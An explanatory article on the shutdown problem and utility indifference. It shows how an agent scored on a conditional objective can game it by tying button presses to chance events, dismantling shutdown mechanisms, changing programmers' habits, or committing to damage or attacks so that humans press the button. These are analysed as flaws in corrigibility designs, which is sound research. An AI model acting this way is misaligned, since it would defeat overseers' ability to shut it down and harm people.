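# How agents can exploit conditional objectives by tying their actions to chance events

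## Conditional averages, interventions and the shutdown button

A conditional objective scores an action by its average outcome in only those cases where a stated event, the condition, holds. An engineer might, for example, rate a machine's plans by how well things go when nobody presses its shutdown button. An agent that maximises such a score can raise it by making the condition hold when a coin toss or lottery draw comes out well and fail when it comes out badly. The bad cases then drop out of the average, so the score rises even though good draws are no more likely and nothing in the world has improved.

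AI safety researchers described this exploit in 2015, in work on machines that let people switch them off. Philosophers had been arguing about a related problem since 1981, when David Lewis criticized one theory of rational choice for recommending "managing the news". Readers need a little probability theory and decision theory to follow either discussion.

### Averages over all the cases and over some of them

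An agent's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket that gains 99 with probability 1% and loses 1 with probability 99% has an expected utility of 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0. This is the same as not playing, so the lottery is fair.

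The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B)

The conditional expectation E[U | B] is the average of U weighted by these conditional probabilities. To compute it, one discards every case in which B does not occur, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one, and averages U over the remaining cases.

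Suppose a friend watches the draw for the ticket-holder. She always phones after a win but only half the time after a loss, so the phone rings with probability 0.01 + 0.495 = 0.505. Given that it rings, the chance of a win is 0.01 / 0.505, or about 2%, and the conditional expectation of the ticket is (0.01 × 99 − 0.495 × 1) / 0.505, or about 0.98. The ticket is no better than before, and the average is higher only because it leaves out half of the losing cases.

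### Learning that an event holds and making it hold

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause it. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) uses this example to distinguish predictions based on observing a variable from predictions based on intervening on it. Atmospheric pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so a person who reads the barometer can infer the pressure and, from that, the weather. If someone moves the needle by hand, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, so it carries no information about rain.

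The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. Pr(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y = y after observing that X = x. Pr(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y = y after an intervention sets X to x from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains how to calculate the second. One draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, deletes every arrow that points into X, fixes X at x, and recomputes the probabilities. Setting X this way can affect only the variables downstream of it.

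The gap between the two numbers can be large. In one of Waldmann and Hagmayer's experiments, participants learned about four substances in animals' blood. The first was raised in half of the animals and caused raised levels of two others, H and X. X then raised the fourth, S. An animal with naturally raised H is certain to have raised S. If an experimenter raises H by inoculation, the probability of raised S stays at 50%. Across four such experiments, people made different predictions for the two situations, even though they had only observed and never intervened.

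The phone works the same way. When it rings because the friend has dialled, the chance of a win goes up to 2%. A ticket-holder who calls it from another handset still has a 1% chance, and the ticket is still worth 0.

### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who wrongly concludes that she shouldn't study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, but she overlooks that studying changes the probability of passing. The probabilities in an expected utility have to depend on the act somehow, and decision theorists disagree about which sort of dependence should count.

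According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best, counting the act as evidence. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the two side by side by splitting the state of the world in two. The factors C are downstream of the act A, which means that the act has a causal influence on them. The factors K are upstream, which here covers everything that isn't downstream. With u for utility, the value of an act is

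EDT: Σ_K Pr(K | A) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ_K Pr(K) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

The two formulas have the same inner sum, which averages over what the act might bring about given a fixed background. They differ only in how they weight each background K. EDT uses Pr(K | A), so the act counts as evidence about things it cannot influence, while CDT uses Pr(K).

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal models shows how much this can matter. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2 and can't tell when she has it. The deficiency raises both her probability of eating a banana and her probability of getting a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas don't cause migraines. She gains 1 from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she doesn't. Under EDT, the expected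 value of eating is therefore about −12 and that of abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. If she instead treats her act as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The expected values are then −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat the banana.

There is an argument for the evidential advice, though many people find it bad. Someone who wants to know how things will go if she does A has reason to look only at the worlds in which she does A, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K in those worlds. The encyclopedia also notes that if Cheryl believes from the start that she is intervening, the correlation disappears from her beliefs and the two theories agree.

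Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed another rule, functional decision theory (FDT), which intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than on the physical act. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure.

The standard test for all these theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given one-boxing and $11,000 given two-boxing, so an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, because the prediction has already been made and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction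 was. An FDT agent takes one box, because it treats the prediction as depending on the same procedure as the choice. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

These differences don't matter in most everyday choices. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three rules lead to the same choice whenever the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them.

### The shutdown problem

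Most goals give an agent some reason to keep running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if ..." (quoted in Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*). This is a worry if the goal contains a mistake and the people in charge want to stop the agent and fix it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a small formal problem. An agent acts, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. There are two utility functions to work with. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt at writing down what they want. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent

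- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent the press;
- has no incentive to cause it;
- builds subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if the button stays up and U_S if it goes down, but it is hard to decide how much shutdown should be worth. Suppose undisturbed work is worth 10, shutdown is worth c, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. With a little effort, the agent can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%, but this reduces the value of its work from 10 to 9. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. Obstructing the press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is more than leaving it alone if c is below 7.75. Provoking the press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is more than leaving it alone if c is above 10.25.

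Soares and colleagues prove the general version. An agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent shutdown if shutdown gives it too little utility, and to cause shutdown if it gives too much. They consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that someone else presses it. The safe range between the two failures narrows as interfering takes less utility. If interfering reduces utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe values of c run only from 9.775 to 10.025.

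The difficulty extends beyond agents that strictly maximise expected utility. Thornley proves that agents in a wider class will try to prevent the button press if they prefer the button unpressed, and to cause it if they prefer the button pressed. Such preferences are hard to avoid in a useful agent. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts over either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer among runs of equal length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and don't change with the other options on offer, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs.

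Soares and colleagues think that penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, and so on are the wrong way to suppress the interference. The agent would still stand to gain from interfering, so it would have an incentive to search for methods that the definition of "deception" happened to miss. The researchers wanted an agent with nothing to gain from interfering.

In the numerical example, setting c to exactly 10 achieves that, because shutdown then pays what undisturbed work pays. No fixed number will do for an agent with a long career, however. Its prospects change as it goes along, and an agent that starts out indifferent to the button and then wins a lottery has acquired a reason to protect its winnings from shutdown. The payoff after a press therefore has to follow whatever the agent could have expected without one. Soares and colleagues arranged this with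 a correction term, adapting a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, and schemes of this kind go by the name of utility indifference. The agent then ranks its possible first actions, a1, by

E[U_N | no press; a1]

which is a conditional objective. It averages normal utility over the unpressed cases alone.

The example shows the appeal of this correction. Leaving the button alone now scores 10, while obstructing or provoking a press scores 9. The probability of a press no longer affects the comparison, so the agent won't sacrifice any normal utility merely to change it. Designers don't have to list forbidden tricks or guess the right value of c, and the agent acts like an ordinary maximiser of U_N until the button is pressed. Thornley observes that his theorems don't apply to an agent with such a correction, because its preferences vary with its options. He sees some promise in the approach but points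 to the failures that Soares and colleagues themselves found in it.

### One's own act and a further event

EDT and the shutdown objective are easy to confuse because both contain a conditional average. In EDT, the agent conditions on its own act, so the average includes every case in which it performs that act, lucky or unlucky. The controversy is over whether the act should count as evidence about the background circumstances.

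The shutdown formula also includes an act, after the semicolon, which Soares and colleagues use to fix the probabilities of what the agent will observe. The condition after the bar, that the button is not pressed, excludes cases that may well happen once the agent has acted, and the act can affect which cases those are. Switching from EDT to CDT doesn't change this. Even if we treat the act as an intervention and write E[U_N | no press, do(a1)], we still average only over the cases where the button is not pressed.

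The lottery ticket illustrates the difference. Suppose that before the draw, the ticket-holder asks the friend to phone if the ticket wins and not if it loses. The request neither influences the draw nor provides evidence about it, so the ticket is still worth 0 according to both EDT and CDT. But its average value across the cases where the friend phones is now 99.

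## The exploit in its general form

The ticket-holder's arrangement with her friend was harmless because nobody scored her on the calls. Suppose an agent with a conditional objective holds the same ticket. The agent has a shutdown button, and its score is its expected utility in the cases where the button isn't pressed. Nobody else plans to press the button, but before the draw the agent can build a device that checks the result and presses the button if the ticket loses.

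The device doesn't affect the draw, so the ticket still has a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1, and its plain average is still 0. But the button now stays up only after a win, so the conditional average includes only wins.

| Plan | Plain average | Average given that the button stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Don't play | 0 | 0 |
| Play | 0 | 0 |
| Play, with the device | 0 | 99 |

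These figures include only the ticket's gains and losses. The device also shuts the agent down 99 times out of 100, and any harm this does to other people is missing from the score too.

The lottery's numbers come from a 2010 online exchange about an early indifference scheme. Soares and colleagues later made the same point with a coin toss and a small mechanical arm, and noted that the favorable outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose the ticket wins 99 with a probability of one in a million and otherwise loses 1,000. Its plain average is about −1,000, but with the device it still scores 99. The agent would also build the device if it cost 98 whatever the result, because the fair lottery would then score 99 − 98 = 1, which beats not playing, even though its plain average would fall to −98.

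### The gain as a covariance

A short identity gives the size of the gain for any condition and any gamble. Write C for the condition, and let 1_C be a variable that equals 1 when C holds and 0 when it fails. The average of 1_C is Pr(C). Multiplying U by 1_C keeps the utility of the cases where C holds and replaces the rest with 0, so

E[U | C] = E[U × 1_C] / Pr(C)

The covariance of two variables measures how far they rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

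Cov(U, 1_C) = E[U × 1_C] − E[U] × Pr(C)

Dividing the second line by Pr(C) and substituting the first gives

E[U | C] − E[U] = Cov(U, 1_C) / Pr(C)

The left side is how much the agent's score exceeds its true average utility. It is positive only if the condition tends to hold when utility is high. For the lottery with the device, E[U × 1_C] is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 and E[U] is 0, so the covariance is 0.99. Dividing by Pr(C) = 0.01 gives the gain of 99.

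A device that pressed the button at random, however often, would gain the agent nothing because the covariance would be 0. If the device instead pressed the button after a win, the score would fall to −1, and the agent would have a reason to dismantle it.

Dividing by Pr(C) lets the agent drop its losing cases without penalty. The score is the same as if every case in which C fails had scored the average of the cases in which C holds. In the lottery, the ticket loses and the device presses the button in 99% of cases, and each of these counts as though it had paid 99.

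Survey statisticians use the same identity to measure selection bias. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, consider a large data set that covers only part of a population, such as the users of one credit card. The average in the data set differs from the average in the population by the covariance between being in the data and the quantity of interest, divided by the fraction of the population in the data. They also break the squared error into three factors. Taking square roots and applying the result to the agent gives

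gain = ρ × σ × √((1 − Pr(C)) / Pr(C))

where ρ is the correlation between U and 1_C, and σ is the standard deviation of U, a measure of its spread. In the lottery ρ is 1, and the other two factors are both √99, or about 9.95.

Since ρ can't exceed 1, this version limits the gain. If the condition holds half the time, the score can exceed the true average by at most one standard deviation. If it holds 90% of the time, the limit is a third of a standard deviation. A large gain relative to σ therefore requires a condition that usually fails. This limit gives designers little protection, because the agent can increase σ by gambling for higher stakes.

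### Bets on the condition

An agent can also raise the covariance by changing what it stands to gain or lose in each case, without influencing the condition. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that values paperclips and has the conditional objective. Someone offers it a bet that creates one paperclip if the button isn't pressed and destroys a million if it is. With a 90% chance of a press, the bet destroys about 900,000 paperclips on average, but the agent still accepts because its score counts only the paperclip it gains.

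The same work proves that the trouble isn't peculiar to this formula. It starts from two principles that sound reasonable for an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to some event:

- if two acts make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility;
- if one act does better than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that act.

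Suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1. The courier persuades whichever king he visits to consider surrender, which leaves that king's country with a 10% chance of victory. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

Once the destination is fixed, betting against the host country is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and betting on it is worth 0.1, so the first principle favours betting against the host. But whichever country wins, the agent gains 0.1 by sending the same bet to the country it is betting on, because it avoids the fee. The second principle therefore favours switching the destination. After the switch, the first principle favours changing the bet, and so on around all four options, so any agent that satisfies both principles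 has circular preferences. A maximiser of the conditional objective satisfies the second principle, so it has to violate the first, as it does with the paperclips.

### When the agent has limited control

The device in the lottery works perfectly, but a real one might jam, or the programmers might press the button for reasons of their own. Suppose that for each outcome x the agent chooses the probability q(x) that the condition holds, and can choose it only between a floor and a ceiling. If p(x) is the probability of the outcome, the score is

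S = Σ p(x) q(x) x / Σ p(x) q(x)

This is a weighted average, and extra weight on any number pulls a weighted average towards that number. The slope of S with respect to q(x) is p(x)(x − S) / Pr(C), which is positive if x is above the current score and negative if x is below it. The agent can therefore improve any plan that doesn't use the ceiling for every outcome above its own score and the floor for every outcome below. The best plan is a threshold rule, and the threshold is the score that the plan itself achieves. At that score,

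ceiling × E[amount by which U exceeds S] = floor × E[amount by which U falls short of S]

where each average counts 0 for the outcomes on the other side of S. As S rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so only one value balances them.

In a simple example, the agent's utility is the number rolled on a fair die. After any roll, the agent can raise the probability that the button stays up to a ceiling of 1, but it can't lower it below a floor of 0.1. Without interference the average is 3.5, so the agent might start by using the ceiling for 4, 5 and 6 and the floor for 1, 2 and 3. This scores (4 + 5 + 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3)) / 3.3, or about 4.73. The 4 is now below the score, so the agent moves it to the floor. This raises the score to (5 + 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)) / 2.4 = 5.0, which no further change can improve.

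| Rolls at the ceiling | Probability that the condition holds | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.85 | 3.94 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.70 | 4.36 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.55 | 4.73 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.40 | 5.00 |
| 6 only | 0.25 | 5.00 |

The last two rows tie because a roll of 5 equals the score, so its weight doesn't matter. The balance condition confirms the answer because the 6 exceeds 5 by 1, and the four lower rolls fall short by a total of 10, which the floor of 0.1 reduces to 1.

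Only the ratio between ceiling and floor affects the result, because a common factor in every q(x) cancels in the formula for S. An agent that can vary the chance of the button staying up only between 1% and 10% also reaches 5.0. An observer could therefore see frequent presses in one case and almost constant presses in the other, even though the gain is the same.

An imperfect device still raises the fair lottery's score substantially. The score rises from 0 to about 8.2 if the device misses one loss in ten, to about 49 if it misses one in a hundred, and to about 90 if it misses one in a thousand.

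Threshold rules of this kind are familiar in statistics. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) starts from a method by Aronow and Lee for samples in which some people were more likely to appear than others, by an unknown factor up to a fixed limit. The method finds the highest and lowest population averages that fit the sample, and the weights that produce these extremes take one value below a threshold and another above it. In the paper's example, 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority averaged 502 on a mathematics test. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take it, the average for all Aymara students could be anywhere from 410 to 591.

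Miratrix and colleagues consider such ranges too pessimistic for many surveys, because a sharp jump in the weights often implies an implausible population. Their argument doesn't apply to an agent that sets the probabilities itself, because the agent has every reason to put a sharp jump exactly where the calculation places it.

The extreme average is called an expectile. Delbaen (2013), in *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*, studies the cautious version used for financial risk, which is the lowest average obtainable when the largest weight is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. He shows that the extreme weightings have only two levels. The agent seeks the highest average instead, so it puts the high weight on the good outcomes.

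### What the exploit requires

To raise its score by coupling the condition to a chance event, an agent needs all of the following:

- it can affect whether the condition holds;
- it can make the condition respond to the chance event;
- its objective divides by the probability of the condition;
- its plan outlasts the bad news.

Suppose first that the agent can't affect the condition, because a sealed coin toss unrelated to the draw decides whether the button goes down. The button then stays up half the time whether the agent wins or loses, and the conditional average of the lottery is (0.005 × 99 − 0.495 × 1) / 0.5 = 0. The agent can't filter out the losses. It may still accept terrible bets on the coin, since those work by changing the payoffs.

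The agent can exploit the objective only if the result of the draw can affect whether the button is pressed, either directly or through something that observes the draw. Suppose the agent can guard the button or press it, but the button locks in position before the draw and nobody can predict the result. The agent might raise the probability that the button stays unpressed to 90% or reduce it to 10%, but that probability is the same for winning and losing tickets, so the covariance is 0 and the lottery scores 0.

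The need for a lasting plan is easier to miss. Suppose that the agent has no device and intends to press the button itself if it loses. Once it sees the losing ticket, every remaining case contains the loss, so the average given that the button stays up is −1, however likely the agent makes a press. It no longer gains anything by pressing, and even a slight inconvenience is a reason not to. If it foresees this before the draw, it can't count on itself to press the button later, and it scores the lottery at 0.

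A device solves the problem because it presses the button whether or not the agent still wants it to. A binding promise would also work, as would a second agent told to press the button. Blocking the exploit at this point means denying the agent every such arrangement, which is hard if it can write programs, build machines or hire people. It also helps the agent if the button is pressed at the same moment the bad news arrives, because the agent then has no chance to reconsider.

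### Scores without the division

The remaining requirement is division by Pr(C). Without it, the score is E[U × 1_C], the conditional average multiplied by the probability of the condition. Cases where the condition fails stay in the average and count as 0.

For the fair lottery, the device now raises the score from 0 to 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. The agent still has a reason to build it, but an ordinary one. A press is worth 0 under the objective and a losing ticket is worth −1, so the agent is replacing one outcome with another that it ranks higher. Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome, including not playing, makes the difference clear.

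| Objective | Don't play | Play | Play, with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Without the division | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Conditional average, all utilities raised by 10 | 10 | 10 | 109 |
| Without the division, all utilities raised by 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.09 |

With the division, the gain from the device is 99 in both versions. Without the division, the agent rejects the device in the second version, because a losing ticket is now worth 9 and the device would reduce that to 0. If all the utilities were negative, the agent would want the button pressed in every case, with or without a lottery.

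Leaving out the division amounts to setting the value of shutdown to 0. Whether the agent tries to prevent or cause a button press then depends on how its other utilities compare with 0, as in the numerical shutdown example.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and prove that this is equivalent to the agent receiving a reward of 0 forever after it dies. A version of the agent that knows its true environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1 and seeks it if they run from −1 to 0, even though subtracting 1 from every reward normally wouldn't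 change an agent's behaviour.

Martin and colleagues also describe normalised probabilities, which are divided at each step by their total so that they add up to 1. An agent that planned with these would condition on surviving each step, and whether the lottery exploit worked would depend on the timing. It would work if a device killed the agent before it could observe a loss, because the draw and the death would fall within one step and the division would raise the probability of a win from 1% to 100%. If the agent saw the result first and faced a 99% chance of death one step later, a loss would still have a probability of 99%, because the division at the later step would only rescale the probabilities of what could happen after the loss.

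## A shutdown button with a conditional correction

Soares and colleagues wanted a correction term that would leave their agent indifferent to its shutdown button. When they worked out what an agent with that term maximises, they found a conditional average, though they hadn't set out to give the agent a conditional objective.

### The correction term

Their model has three time steps: a first action, a1; a single observation, which includes whether anyone has pressed the button; and a second action, a2. For each first action, the agent has a probability for every observation that might follow. Its utility U combines the normal utility U_N with the shutdown utility U_S:

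U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody does

The correction term f(a1) is the difference between two averages:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first average is a bonus that compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses through a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second is a penalty that subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. If normal work averages 10 after some first action and shutdown averages 3, the correction is 7, and the agent's average utility after a press is 3 + 7 = 10.

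Designers can work out the agent's last step first and then calculate f, so the definition isn't circular. Both averages depend on what the agent will do at the last step, which depends on U, which contains f. But by then f(a1) is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to every option doesn't change which option is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks the same a2 as an agent that maximises U_S alone, whatever the size of the correction. The agent also meets the designers' first requirement, because it shuts down when someone presses the button.

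### What the agent maximises

Soares and colleagues prove in four steps that the expected value of U after any first action a1 equals E[U_N | no press; a1].

1. In the cases without a press, U is simply U_N, so its average over those cases is E[U_N | no press; a1]. Call this number v.
2. In the cases with a press, U is U_S + f(a1), so its average is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1).
3. Substituting the definition of f(a1) cancels the two shutdown averages and leaves v.
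4. The overall average is Pr(no press) × v + Pr(press) × v. The probabilities add up to 1, so this is v.

Before the observation, the probability of a press doesn't affect the agent's choice, as the designers intended. The agent chooses exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

The agent only ranks its options as if it held that false belief. Its forecasts can be perfectly accurate, and it may know that a press is almost certain. The exploit is possible because the agent can use these forecasts to decide which cases will end in a press.

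### The coin and the arm

In the paper's example, the agent observes the result of a coin toss as well as the state of the button. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button on tails.

If the agent only watches, heads and tails are equally likely given no press, so the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays up only after heads. The probability of heads given no press is then 1 and the score is 10, so the agent builds the arm.

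The correction term shows where the extra 5 comes from. If shutdown is again worth 3, the bonus with the arm is 10 and the penalty is 3, so the correction is 7.

| First action | Utility after heads | Utility after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 10 |

The bonus was supposed to replace what the agent would have had if nobody had pressed the button, which is 0 after tails. The formula gives 10 because it estimates the loss from cases where the button wasn't pressed, and the arm has ensured that the coin landed heads in all of them.

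The theorem that makes the agent look safe also allows this. It implies that the agent won't give up any v to change the probability of a press. But v is itself a conditional average, and the arm raises that average, so the agent gives up no v by using the arm.

In the reverse case, someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so the agent scores 0 if it leaves the arm alone and 5 if it removes it. The agent therefore has an incentive to dismantle a shutdown mechanism, which violates the requirement that it have no incentive to prevent a press.

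The mechanism could be the programmers' habit. Soares and colleagues point out that if people tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change those people. Suppose the programmers press the button after 90% of heads and never after tails. The agent's score is (0.05 × 10) / 0.55, or about 0.9, and it would rise to 5 if the programmers lost the habit. Such a habit would be reasonable if U_N were flawed, since the outcomes it rates highest may be the ones that alarm people most.

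In the worst case, the agent can't reach the button but can commit itself to doing damage whenever its luck is bad, so that the programmers shut it down then. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the problem as an incentive to "terrify the user whenever it gets a setback".

Some arithmetic shows how much damage the agent would accept. Suppose that after tails it causes damage that lowers U_N by d, and that the programmers respond by pressing the button with probability r. The damage counts against the agent only in the cases where they fail to respond, so its score is

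(10 − (1 − r) × d) / (2 − r)

This exceeds 5, the score for just watching the toss, whenever d is less than 5r / (1 − r). If the programmers respond half the time, the agent accepts damage of up to 5. If they respond 90% of the time, the limit is 45, and at 99% it is 495, although the agent has only 10 at stake on the coin. The plan therefore becomes more attractive as the programmers become more vigilant. Damage that U_N fails to register does not lower the agent's score, however vigilant they are.

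### The infinite improbability drive

Benja Fallenstein, one of the paper's co-authors, retold the plan with a lottery ticket and a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. When the agent assumes that the button won't be pressed, it is therefore also assuming that the ticket will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author, called this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. If the agent can get its button pressed whenever an event doesn't happen, it acts as if it could make that event happen, however unlikely the event is.

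With the device, the fair lottery again scores 99, but here the agent actually receives 99 in every case. A winning ticket yields 99, and after a losing one the correction term raises the value of shutdown to the average of the unpressed cases, which is also 99.

Other ways of making an agent ignore the probability of a press have the same weakness. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a former reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, describes an agent with no correction term. This agent gives a fixed weight of 75% to the average of U_N without a press and 25% to the average of U_S with one. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as though the commitment had cut the probability of an impact to 25%. The agent in the 2015 paper would act as though the same commitment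 had cut it to 0. With the fair lottery, the device adds 0.75 × 99 = 74.25 to the fixed-weight agent's score.

### Whether the agent still wants the press after losing

This scheme faces the same objection, that an agent gains nothing from a button press once it has seen its bad luck. But how strong the objection is here depends on what happens to the correction term in the meantime.

Suppose the correction stays fixed after the first action, and the agent can act between the toss and the press. Pressing the button is still worth 10 to the agent and carrying on is worth 0, so it presses the button itself and doesn't need the arm. A fixed correction also brings back the problem of the lottery winner, since an agent that has done better than expected has a reason to prevent its button from being pressed.

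Soares and colleagues therefore note that an agent that acts over more steps needs a new bonus and penalty for every partial history (the sequence of actions and observations so far). The objection is correct for this kind of agent, because once it has seen tails, a press is worth 0, the same as carrying on, so an arm that waited until then would be useless to it.

In the paper's example, the agent learns the result of the toss and the button press at the same time, because both belong to one observation. When they are separate, the agent can delegate the task and avoid observing the result. The 2010 exchange that supplied the numbers for the fair lottery describes such a plan. The agent builds a second agent and tells it to enter a draw at 11 p.m., to attack its maker if the ticket loses, and otherwise to send the winnings at 1 a.m. The maker then stops observing anything until after midnight,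 when it either learns of the attack or knows that it has won. It never knows that it has lost while it still has time to call off the attack.

Even an agent that found out early might leave the arm running, because dismantling it takes effort and the correction makes the agent unwilling to spend any effort preventing a press.

The destructive plan is harder to carry out. Damage lowers U_N, so an agent that saw tails and could still choose would refuse to cause any. It would have to commit in advance, for example by writing a program to do the damage, and then avoid learning how the coin landed until the programmers had decided whether to press the button. An agent that can write software and suspend itself for a few hours could do both.

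### A simulated arm and other corrections

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) built the arm into a simulator. The agent runs a car factory and normally makes ten cars per time step. People can press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. Petrol cars earn the agent 2 each before the button is pressed and −2 each afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. At the third step, the agent can build the arm for free and gamble. If it wins, it makes 20 cars in that step. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Holtman tested agents with different corrections at several odds of winning.

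| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 correction | Holtman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 40% | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 50% | Refuses | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 60% | Refuses | Gambles | Gambles |
| 70% | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

At 30%, the agent with the 2015 correction still takes the gamble, even though gambling produces six cars on average instead of ten. The uncorrected agent is more cautious than the odds alone would justify, because a loss also ends its profitable petrol production early. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and searches every option, so the table confirms the 2015 reasoning but doesn't show how a less capable agent would behave.

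The simulator also revealed a problem with the correction. If the agent is certain that people will press the button at the next step, calculating E[U_N | no press; a1] requires dividing by zero. When Holtman had the program use 0 for the undefined value, the agent diverted production into lobbying people to delay the press.

The obvious remedy is to drop the conditions and use E[U_N; a1] − E[U_S; a1] as the correction. This did much better in the simulator, but an agent with enough influence lobbied to have the button pressed earlier. The correction revalues the agent's last action before the press. The nine petrol cars from a step spent lobbying are worth 18 under U_N and −18 under U_S, so the agent receives a bonus of 36. Because it discounts later rewards, the bonus is worth more to it if the press comes sooner.

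Holtman's own correction starts later. He takes the state of the world at the moment of the press, works out what an agent with the normal rewards would earn from there, and subtracts what an agent with the shutdown rewards would earn. The gamble is over by then, so a loser receives a loser's prospects. Applying the three corrections to the coin gives these scores:

| Basis of the bonus after a press | Watch the toss | Build the arm |
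|---|---|---|
| Average over the unpressed cases | 5 | 10 |
| Average over all the cases | 5 | 7.5 |
| Prospects at the moment of the press | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, a press after tails gives the agent 5, the average expected before the toss. The arm then protects the agent against tails without giving anything up, so the agent still builds it. Only the last correction removes the gain from building the arm.

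However, Holtman's indifferent agent still sometimes causes its own shutdown, because it takes the gamble with the arm attached when the odds are favourable. Holtman suggests making the arm expensive and letting the agent gamble without it. This gives the agent a reason to leave the arm out, but the designers have to guarantee that every such device costs something.

### The likeness to evidential decision theory

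Soares and colleagues concluded that their agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. This reminded them of EDT and of Lewis's complaint about managing the news. The resemblance is partial, because an EDT agent that maximised plain U_N, with shutdown after tails worth 0, would value watching the toss and building the arm equally, at 5, and so would have no reason to build the arm.

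They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might repair the fault. The bonus would then depend on what would have happened if the button had stayed up, rather than on what happens in the cases where it does stay up. After tails, the coin would still have shown tails, so the bonus would be 0. They left the details to future work, and thought this fault looked easier to fix than the agent's refusal to accept even the slightest loss to make the machines and programs it builds obey the button.

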